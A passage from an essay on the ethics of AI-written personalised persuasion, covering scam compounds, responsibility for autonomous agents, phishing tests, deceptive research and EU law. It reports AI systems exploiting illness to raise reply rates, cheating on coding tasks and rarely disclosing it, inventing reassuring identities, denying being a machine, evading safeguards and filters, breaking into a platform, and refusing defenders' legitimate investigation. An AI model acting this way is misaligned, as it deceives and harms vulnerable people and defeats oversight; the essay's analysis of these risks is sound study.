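Coercion excuses much of what such a worker does. If he writes to Marta with a supervisor standing behind him, she has still been wronged, but her complaint is mainly against the people who forced him. Under the non-punishment principle, states should protect trafficked people from prosecution for crimes they committed as a direct result of being trafficked. South-East Asian governments have accepted this principle in a regional convention, and guidance issued in 2025 applies it to online scamming. A team leader who is free to leave but stays for the commission does not have this excuse.

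In a scam compound, most workers are already too afraid to refuse, so replacing them with models would remove little of the protection that refusals give targets. The loss may be larger in lawful organisations, where people can object without risking their lives. A copywriter at a charity can tell her manager that a letter is cruel, and the manager then has to answer her or find another writer.

### Whether automation would free the workers

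Automation might remove one wrong, forced labour, while increasing another, fraud. There is some support for the first effect. Most staff in the Myanmar division that Gressel and colleagues studied did scripted chat, which is also the work most suited to automation. Ang (2025), in *AI may replace people in Southeast Asia’s scam complexes*, quotes the researcher Ling Li, who thinks models may eventually take over the later steps as well. If they do, syndicates will have less reason to traffic people for this work.

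So far, however, syndicates have mostly given AI to the workers they already hold. Koorimannil used software built on American models and chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift, while supervisors walked between the desks with electric batons. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates security threats, examined two sets of scammers' tools, one of which combined more than 20 AI models to analyse employees' behaviour and track changes in their targets' mood, probably to check whether workers were meeting their quotas. OHCHR reports that criminals use AI to search social media for people in financial trouble whom they can recruit by deception. AI can therefore make forced labour more productive and easier to control.

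Scam compounds have persisted. The Associated Press found at least 25 new ones in Myanmar after a crackdown in late 2025, and Scherling (2026), in *Amid Crackdown, Few Signs of a Slowdown in Scam Compounds*, describes a similar situation in the region in August 2026.

Replacing all the trafficked scam workers with AI might not end the trafficking. Stephanie Baroud, an Interpol analyst whom Ang interviewed, expects criminal networks to use their trafficking routes for other purposes. Li worries that governments will lose interest in the scams once their own citizens are no longer at risk of being trafficked, and that police will find fewer informants.

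The people who remained would also be less likely to inform. If models took over the scripted jobs, which make up 87% of the Myanmar division, about 39 of its 300 people would be left, including managers, money launderers, technicians and the specialists who extract the money. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that syndicates consider extracting the money too important to automate. Most people in these remaining jobs presumably chose them, and they would have more to lose from an investigation than a trafficked worker does.

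A fair comparison has to include how much people gain when they are no longer at risk of being trafficked. But that gain doesn't help the syndicate justify automated fraud, because the syndicate could spare both the workers and the targets by stopping. The trade-off matters more to governments, which will have to decide whether to keep pursuing scams when the only victims are the people who lose money.

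### Who answers for an agent's choices

When a trafficked worker writes a cruel message, we can look for the person who ordered it, but in an automated campaign there may be no such person. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) examine this problem for agents that break into computers in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*. They argue that such agents are indeterminate, or hard to determine in advance, in three respects.

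An agent's behaviour is indeterminate because a language model can respond differently to the same instructions, and the reason it gives for an action may not be the real cause. The operator, or the company that supplies the model, can also replace the model after the agent goes on sale. The agent's impact is indeterminate because its builders give it a general aim and a set of tools rather than one known target. Its users are indeterminate because people no longer need years of training to do the work it does, so they may also lack the ethical education that came with that training.

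Happe and colleagues accept that older security tools had one or another of these features, but argue that other limits used to compensate. For example, a tool with unpredictable effects was less worrying if only a few trained people could use it, but that protection disappears when anyone can.

The analysis fits persuasion fairly well, with one qualification. An agent that writes to people is less predictable than a mail-merge program, but so is a human con artist or fundraiser. We have long held employers responsible for their staff, even though employers can't foresee everything their staff will say. Happe and colleagues draw on the same idea in suggesting that the person who delegates a task to an agent remains responsible for its foreseeable actions.

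The philosopher Luciano Floridi would spread responsibility much more widely. According to Happe and colleagues' summary of his 2016 paper on "faultless responsibility", a network of people and programs can cause a serious wrong through steps that are each harmless. He proposes that everyone who helped cause the outcome should by default bear full responsibility for it, whatever they intended, although there can be grounds for overriding this default.

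His proposal prevents each contributor from shifting blame to the next. But it seems harsh to blame people for something they could neither foresee nor prevent. Happe and colleagues imagine a developer who builds the best available safeguards into an agent. Later, a user or supplier replaces the underlying model with a stronger one that gets past those safeguards in a way nobody could have foreseen. The developer helped to cause what follows, but blaming them would mean judging their decision by knowledge that nobody had when they made it.

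Floridi's view is easier to accept if we separate blame from the duty to put things right. A driver who hits a child through no fault of her own should still stop and help.

### An agent that learns to exploit illness

Suppose a charity that funds kidney research gives an AI agent a single instruction, to raise the reply rate to its emails. The agent can search the web and revises its messages based on the replies. Within two months, it is writing mainly to people who have posted about a recent diagnosis. It usually writes to them in the first week, when they are frightened, and tells them that research can't wait. Every sentence in the emails is true, and the reply rate has doubled. Nobody at the charity chose this tactic or knows about it.

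A swindler gives the same agent the same instruction, writes in the charity's name and keeps the donations. He never told the agent to look for sick people, but this hardly excuses him, because he had no right to send any of the messages and he set a system to find whoever would respond most readily to a lie. His ignorance might make him less cruel than someone who chose the sick deliberately, but he is guilty of the fraud and of the foreseeable harm it did to them.

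The charity had a legitimate purpose, so its responsibility depends more on what it could have known and done. Anyone who rewards a system only for replies can foresee that it may find some objectionable way of getting them, and should therefore check how it gets them. The charity might say that nobody could have predicted the agent would exploit illness, but it didn't need to foresee the exact tactic to know that it should check. It could ask for replies without asking how the agent would get them, just as the participants with the dial could ask for profit without asking what it would take.

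The charity also had easy ways to control the agent. It could have kept medical information out of the research and looked at who was replying. Heiding's team needed about a minute to check each email, so reading fifty a week would have taken less than an hour. Waiting for the agent to report a problem would not have been enough. In the coding experiments in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), agents that cheated gave the user a clear explanation of the underlying conflict in only 27% of cases. The charity is therefore negligent, though not malicious.

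A ban on using medical information would have covered this tactic, but like the university's rule about bereavement, it applies only to what somebody anticipated. Checking results can also reveal tactics that nobody thought to forbid.

Now suppose the charity banned medical information and read its fifty emails, but the supplier upgraded the model overnight. The new version inferred illness from small changes in what people posted, and wrote messages that looked innocent to a reviewer. The charity is much less to blame, perhaps not at all. But it should stop the campaign as soon as it finds out, tell the recipients what happened and offer to refund any donations. If it continues because the reply rate is high, it has chosen to use the tactic.

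#### The tool-builder

The company that sold the agent designed it to learn from replies and let customers run it by naming a single goal. Köbis and colleagues recommend against interfaces that make it easy for people to claim they didn't know how a machine would carry out their instructions. The company could exclude medical details by default, show customers which kinds of people the agent was targeting, and, as the researchers did, automatically add specific bans to the instructions. Happe and colleagues also want tool-builders to publish what their agent should refuse to do and which refusals they can't guarantee. A company that warns its customers honestly is less responsible, but a warning buried in the manual doesn't excuse an unsafe default.

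Some tool-builders' responsibility is much closer to the swindler's. The companies that C4ADS investigated advertised heavily on Telegram, took cryptocurrency and sold features for hiding identities and passing targets from one scammer to another. C4ADS concludes they were probably marketing to criminals. A company that designs its product for fraudsters can't plausibly say it only makes translation software.

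#### The model-maker

The company that trained the model knows the least about any particular recipient, but its decisions affect every campaign that uses the model. In Squire's results, Grok refused all of the ordinary scams and Opus usually protected the buyer, which weakens the excuse that nothing can be done about such scams. Companies whose models invented a name and phone number to reassure a suspicious buyer could at least try to match those results.

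Subtler campaigns are harder to stop. A kind message to someone with kidney disease looks much the same whether the sender wants to help or to exploit her. Gressel and colleagues tested three commonly used safety filters on romance-baiting conversations, and the filters flagged none of them, probably because sympathy and friendly questions are harmless in themselves. A company that runs its model on its own servers can look for patterns across many conversations, but this means monitoring customers who have done nothing wrong. Happe and colleagues recommend this kind of controlled access, with thorough identity checks, for models with dangerous hacking abilities. The same reasoning would apply to a model that was unusually good at deceiving people.

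Refusals can also hinder legitimate work. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The platform's staff wanted to use Anthropic's Opus to investigate, but it refused because of its cybersecurity safeguards, so they turned to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Model-makers have to consider people investigating attacks when they decide what to block.

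Once a company releases an open-weight model, it can't monitor users or stop them removing the safeguards. Its main responsibility is therefore to test the model beforehand and decide what to release. The company isn't an accomplice to every later fraud, but it can't treat misuse as a surprise if its own tests showed that the model would readily carry out a fraud.

#### The platform

An email provider or messaging service may be able to see that one sender is writing to thousands of sick people, which no recipient can see. It also receives complaints that the charity never hears about. Meta told Ang that it had banned more than 6.8 million WhatsApp accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of 2025. This shows that platforms can act on a large scale, but not what share of scams they catch. Jacob Sims, an expert on transnational crime, told Ang that platforms hesitate to go further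 because they would also block some innocent users. Blocking innocent users does harm them, but they can appeal and get their accounts back, whereas someone who has sent her savings to a scammer may never recover them.

OHCHR holds that platforms have a responsibility to look for such harms even where governments don't require it. That responsibility is stronger once a platform discovers misuse, and a single response isn't enough. SpaceX disabled Starlink satellite receivers in Myanmar's scam centres after journalists found more than 2,000 of them in 2025. The Associated Press reported that scammers in at least 13 newly built compounds were using Starlink to get online between March and May 2026.

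## When tests, experiments and campaigns are permissible

Marta's university, a research team and a hospice could all use the same software as a swindler, but for reasons she might accept. The university wants to prepare its staff for real attacks, the researchers want to find out how such attacks work, and the hospice needs money for nursing. Even if these reasons justify writing to her, they may not justify lying to her or searching through her family's affairs.

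### The argument from protection

Employers defend phishing tests mainly on the grounds that staff will receive real phishing anyway. One stolen password can expose the records of thousands of patients or students, and a test lets employees make mistakes without doing harm. They also argue that, now that spear phishing is cheap, staff who have practised only on crude messages will be unprepared for good ones. Czybik and colleagues recommend adding personalised phishing to awareness training for this reason.

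The argument for these tests works only if employers can agree to the deception on their staff's behalf and the tests reduce later harm. If the tests are personalised, using personal details must also improve them enough to justify collecting those details.

#### Consent from somebody else

An employer can authorise testers to attack its mail system because it owns the system, but that doesn't give it the right to let them exploit the trust of the people who use it. Mouton and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in South African radio, where a presenter plays pranks on people with the permission of their friends or relatives. He means no harm and reveals who he is afterwards, but the person he deceives has not agreed to it. Under the duty-based test in their paper, neither a friend's permission nor an employer's is enough to justify the deception.

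The German university came closer to real consent than many employers do. Its staff-elected personnel council approved the tests, including the rule that nobody could opt out. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes a study with weaker authority, run at a large company with the approval of its head of information security. Employees knew the company sometimes ran such exercises, but it told them nothing about this study and did not debrief them afterwards.

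An elected council can refuse on the staff's behalf, while a head of security has little reason to. But Marta may have voted against the council's members, and their approval is not the same as hers.

Asking for volunteers would solve this problem, but the people who declined might be those who most needed practice, and an attacker needs to fool only one of them. This is a good reason to make training compulsory. It doesn't yet justify deceiving people without their consent, because a university could require everyone to study labelled examples of phishing instead. Secret tests are justified only if they teach or measure something that open training can't.

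Whether staff could reasonably accept a test also depends on what happens to those who fail it. Mouton and colleagues warn that these people may feel guilty, and say that managers should take no action against them. The German university recorded clicks anonymously, which protected employees from reprisals but also prevented them from withdrawing, since nobody could remove a person's result without knowing whose it was. Czybik and colleagues prioritised anonymity, and warn against using their design as a general template.

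#### Whether tests reduce harm

Lain and colleagues at ETH Zurich followed 14,733 employees of one company for 15 months from July 2019. The company sent each of them eight fake phishing emails. Half, chosen at random, were shown a training page with an explanation of the mistake, a video and optional quizzes if they fell for an email, and the other half were not. The training group clicked on 3,593 emails and the other group on 3,087, or roughly 6.1% and 5.2% of the emails they received. The training group also went on to do something dangerous, such as entering a password, 27% more often.

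The researchers suspect that the page gave people a false sense of security. In a questionnaire afterwards, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe. Only 151 of the 1,000 employees invited completed the questionnaire, so this explanation is tentative.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, found that training slightly reduced clicks on fake phishing emails. They studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, over eight monthly rounds in 2023. Four groups received different kinds of training when they clicked, while a fifth saw only an error page. On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the fifth. How recently someone had completed the compulsory annual security course made no detectable difference.

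Part of the reason is that few people absorbed the lessons. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and people formally completed fewer than a quarter of them. Employees who didn't click on a month's fake email received no lesson that month, although 56% clicked at least once during the study. People who completed interactive lessons were 19% less likely to click on later emails, but people who finish a voluntary lesson may already be more careful.

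A later study by Lain's group, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found a slightly better result. According to Ho and colleagues' summary, training reduced later failures a little, but people did just as well if they received only emails warning of consequences for failing future tests. Much of the benefit may come from reminding people that phishing exists, which an employer can do without deceiving them.

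Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 17 past phishing-test campaigns covering 19,341 employees of a research university. People who had clicked on one test email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. Most of that gap reflects lasting differences between people. After adjusting for these, the team estimate that clicking and then seeing a lesson raised the chance of clicking next time by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. Everyone who clicked was sent to a lesson, so the estimate can't separate the effect of the lesson from that of clicking. The lesson's design seemed to matter, though, as the increase largely disappeared when the lesson dealt with the emotions and mental shortcuts that phishing exploits, or urged people to report suspicious emails.

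These studies suggest that the usual phishing tests protect people very little and can occasionally make them less careful. Better lessons might change that, but employers also have a more effective measure that involves no deception. In the ETH study, a short warning at the top of an email cut clicks by 64%. The effect would be smaller in practice, because the company put these warnings only on its own test emails, whereas real filters miss some phishing and flag some legitimate messages.

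Besides teaching staff, an employer may also use tests to measure how many of them would click on a phishing link, but this only requires a random sample. If the true rate is about 10%, testing 400 people gives an estimate accurate to within about three percentage points. Testing all 19,000 employees every month needs some further justification.

Practice in reporting might justify deceiving employees with fake phishing emails. Employees in the ETH study kept reporting suspicious emails throughout its 15 months, and about a tenth of the reports of each fake email arrived within five minutes of its delivery. In the last five months, their reports also exposed 252 real large-scale phishing campaigns. This is a real benefit, but the employees had a new reporting button, and nobody has shown that they needed to be deceived to use it.

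#### Whether personal details are worth collecting

Neither the ETH nor the San Diego study used emails tailored to individuals. The reasoning behind personalised tests is plausible, because people who expect phishing to be vague may trust a message that mentions their work. But there is no comparable evidence that practising on personalised messages protects anyone from them.

Employers also don't need personal details to show that their staff can be fooled. In San Diego, 30.8% of recipients clicked on a standard email about a change to the vacation policy. That is higher than the rate for the German researcher's individually written messages, although the two workforces differ in many ways.

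How much a personalised test intrudes on privacy depends on where the details come from. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) describes a hypothetical university whose engineers train a language model on staff emails and then use it to write personalised tests. Those emails would include messages from students, relatives and people at other institutions who have no part in the university's security programme. Czybik and colleagues used only public web pages, kept the profiles on their own servers and deleted them after the study. This is much less intrusive, but public pages can still contain sensitive details, such as the obituary of Marta's mother.

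An employer could instead tailor tests to people's jobs, for example by sending fake invoices to the finance department. Francia and colleagues suggest comparing such training with generic training, and want people to review any AI-written examples first, in case they are unsafe or too invasive. A few employees, such as those who approve large payments, may have a stronger need to see what a well-informed attacker could write about them. This group is small enough for the employer to ask each person's permission.

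### Experiments on people

Researchers usually can't claim that an experiment protects its participants, so they have to justify deception by what others will learn. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) adapts its criteria for deceptive research partly from the US rules on research without informed consent. Under these criteria, the value of the study must warrant the deception, bystanders must face at most minimal harm, and researchers should prefer a controlled setting where feasible.

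*Social Phishing* (2007), an early and influential experiment, fits these criteria badly. Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues collected information about friendships from social networking sites and sent students at Indiana University emails that seemed to come from a friend. Of these students, 72% entered their university password on the researchers' site, compared with 16% of those who received a message from a stranger at the university. An ethics board had approved the study, but neither the students nor the friends whose names the researchers used had consented.

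The researchers explained the experiment afterwards and opened a website for discussion. Some participants called the study unethical or illegal and wanted the researchers dismissed. About 30 of roughly 1,700 people complained to the university, and seven asked to be removed from the study.

We can't infer from these small numbers that the other participants approved. None of the people who commented admitted falling for the email, so embarrassment may have kept others from commenting at all. The best defence of the study is that it demonstrated a danger few people had taken seriously. That defence is weaker for each repeat of the study, which would teach us less while deceiving people just as much.

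Later researchers have found other ways to study personalised deception:

| Study | What participants knew beforehand | Could they refuse? | What they learned afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana students | Nothing | Only once it was over | The purpose of the study |
| German university staff | A phishing exercise was coming | No | That the exercise had ended, with advice for those who clicked |
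| Brigham Young survey | The messages were fake and AI-written | Yes | Nothing further, since nobody had deceived them |
| Week-long WhatsApp study | They would chat with two people | Yes, but on false information | One of the two was a language model |

Czybik and colleagues defend going ahead without individual consent partly because the university would have sent generic phishing emails anyway. This is a fair defence of the generic emails, but not of the profiles or the messages based on them, which existed only because of the research. The case for those depends on the value of the results and on the team's precautions, including reading every email before it was sent.

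The two training studies raise a different problem, because no ethics board judged whether it was acceptable to deceive the employees. Lain and colleagues didn't submit their study to a board because they received only anonymous data. A board at San Diego reviewed Ho and colleagues' request and decided that analysing existing anonymous data wasn't research on human subjects. Both decisions make sense for the analysis, but they didn't cover the deception. The employers had carried that out, and Lain's team had advised on the design. Employees in the groups without training were deceived and got no lesson in return.

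Francia and colleagues used a survey, which involved no deception, because a field test would have meant sending employees false messages that named their colleagues. A survey seems a reasonable substitute for finding out which details make a message convincing.

Even this design involved people who hadn't consented, because participants supplied a colleague's first name, which the survey passed to OpenAI's model with a description of a shared project. The team asked for first names only and warned participants not to enter anything confidential. Checking the model's messages before participants read them would also have been a sensible precaution, but the team documented no such step.

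Gressel and colleagues had a better reason to deceive, because telling participants that one partner was a model would have defeated the purpose of the study. The participants had volunteered and could leave early, but they had agreed to confide in two human beings, and some might not have confided in a machine. Debriefing corrects the false belief but does not undo the disclosure, and it may hurt someone who had grown fond of the partner. The study was therefore defensible largely because it had few participants, daily monitoring and rules for stopping.

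#### The comments on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers used AI accounts to argue with people on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to change it. The accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, and the team measured success by the symbols that users award to comments that change their view. BGR reported that the system tailored its arguments to users' posting histories. The identities it invented included a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, 404 Media reported in *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

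The experiment can be defended in part. A laboratory can't fully reproduce a real argument between strangers, and the forum's users had asked people to change their minds. The comments probably did most readers little harm. Willison notes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that the researchers also reviewed each one before posting it to make sure it wasn't harmful or unethical.

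But the users had invited arguments under rules that ban undisclosed AI. The moderators could have filled the same role as the German personnel council, but they wrote that they would have refused if the researchers had asked. The invented identities make matters worse, because someone who changes their mind when an assault survivor describes her experience is relying on testimony, and here both the survivor and her experience were fictional. A reviewer who looked only for offensive content could approve such a comment.

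The experiment was also less necessary than the WhatsApp study. Other teams have measured how well models persuade people by recruiting participants who knew that they might be talking to an AI. The Zurich team could add only evidence from a natural setting, which is useful but hardly justifies deceiving people for four months.

The university's ethics committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and advised that participants "should be informed as much as possible", iAfrica reported, but the committee's recommendations weren't binding. After the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, the university at first stood by its approval but gave the principal investigator a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). It later promised stricter reviews and consultation with online communities.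 The researchers decided not to publish their results, which respected the moderators' wishes but gave up the knowledge that was supposed to justify the deception.

### A good aim, true content and disclosure

Campaigners and charities can't appeal to security or science, but they often have good aims and nothing to hide. A good aim doesn't by itself make personalised persuasion permissible, even when the aim is to protect the person addressed. In *Persuasion Meets AI*, Díaz Ferreyra, Aïmeur and colleagues (2020) consider software that nudges people to share less about themselves online, so that social engineers have less information to use. They argue that even these protective nudges can threaten people's autonomy when they are highly personalised, and prefer systems that make people aware of the risks they face.

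Another principle is that such nudges should put the user's welfare ahead of the designer's interests. A hospice can't follow this literally, because Marta's fifty pounds will mainly benefit its patients. It is fairer to ask whether she could share the hospice's aim once she knew the facts. She might well share it and still object to a system that writes to her when she is saddest.

True content isn't enough to make a personalised campaign permissible. A true message can omit facts that its reader would want to know, and private messages are also hard for outsiders to compare. Suppose a candidate truthfully tells pensioners that she voted to raise pensions, and young workers that she voted to cut their taxes. Each group might think differently if it saw the other's message. Politicians have always adjusted their speeches to the audience, but journalists and opponents could attend and compare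 them. They can't compare a hundred thousand private messages unless the campaign publishes them. If a campaign would be embarrassed to publish its messages, it has a reason to reconsider them.

Disclosing that a message comes from an AI prevents the kind of false friendship seen in the WhatsApp study and respects people's wish to know whom they are dealing with. That wish can be strong enough that some online communities ban bots to keep their spaces human, as Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* describes. But a label doesn't give people better reasons to believe the message. People in the quiz experiment knew that their partner might be an AI and might mislead them, and Claude still talked many of them out of correct answers.

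Marta may care less about who wrote the hospice's letter than about why it arrived on her mother's birthday. To explain the timing, the hospice would have to tell her what it knew about her and how it had used that information. It could also let her ask for ordinary letters instead, which would cost it little.

### What EU law prohibits

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative systems. The first ban in Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, covers a system only if it uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. These must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also lead someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others. A second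 ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and it also requires material distortion and significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's non-binding guidelines, also from February 2025, explain how it interprets these bans. Harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and its significance depends on factors such as severity, scale and whether it can be reversed. Persuasion that is transparent and respects people's autonomy falls outside the ban. A system that learns manipulative techniques by itself can be covered, even if nobody intended the manipulation. The guidelines don't treat loneliness as a specific social or economic situation, because anyone may experience it, but the first ban can still apply to a system that exploits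 it.

An automated romance scam would easily meet these conditions, though fraud was already a crime. The kidney charity couldn't escape the ban by saying that nobody chose to target frightened patients, because it applies whether or not the effect was intended. But a court would probably not find significant harm if each patient gave ten euros, or if a birthday appeal raised fifty euros from a bereaved daughter. The Act mentions harm to groups, and the guidelines mention scale, but neither settles whether a hundred thousand small losses add up to significant harm.

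Happe and colleagues suggest that the ban restricts the use of AI agents for psychological profiling or social engineering in authorised tests, which seems too broad. A phishing test deliberately deceives people into clicking on something they would otherwise have left alone, but a click that leads to a page of advice doesn't normally cause significant harm. The ban is more likely to apply to a test that could foreseeably cause severe distress, such as one that uses an employee's medical history to frighten her.

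The Act also exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research, as Happe and colleagues point out. This might cover a tool built for one university experiment, but not a commercial testing service. A separate exemption covers research and testing before a product reaches the market, but it excludes tests in real-world conditions, so it wouldn't help a company that tried out its product on another firm's staff. Happe and colleagues add that releasing a research tool as open source might count as putting it into service, which could bring it back under the Act.

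In 2026, the EU revised the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus, which delayed some of the Act's other requirements and extended the bans to AI-generated child abuse material and intimate images made without consent (ALFIE, *EU AI Act implementation*). The new ban took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The conditions for manipulation stayed the same. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) describes a plan to ban ten manipulative website designs, but this isn't yet law.

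Authorities began enforcing the Act's transparency rules on 2 August 2026 (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026). Companies that build AI systems to interact directly with people must now design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The WhatsApp agent denied being a machine, so a commercial version of it would break this rule. A hospice's chat system would comply by introducing itself as an AI, even if it waited until Marta's mother's birthday to do so.
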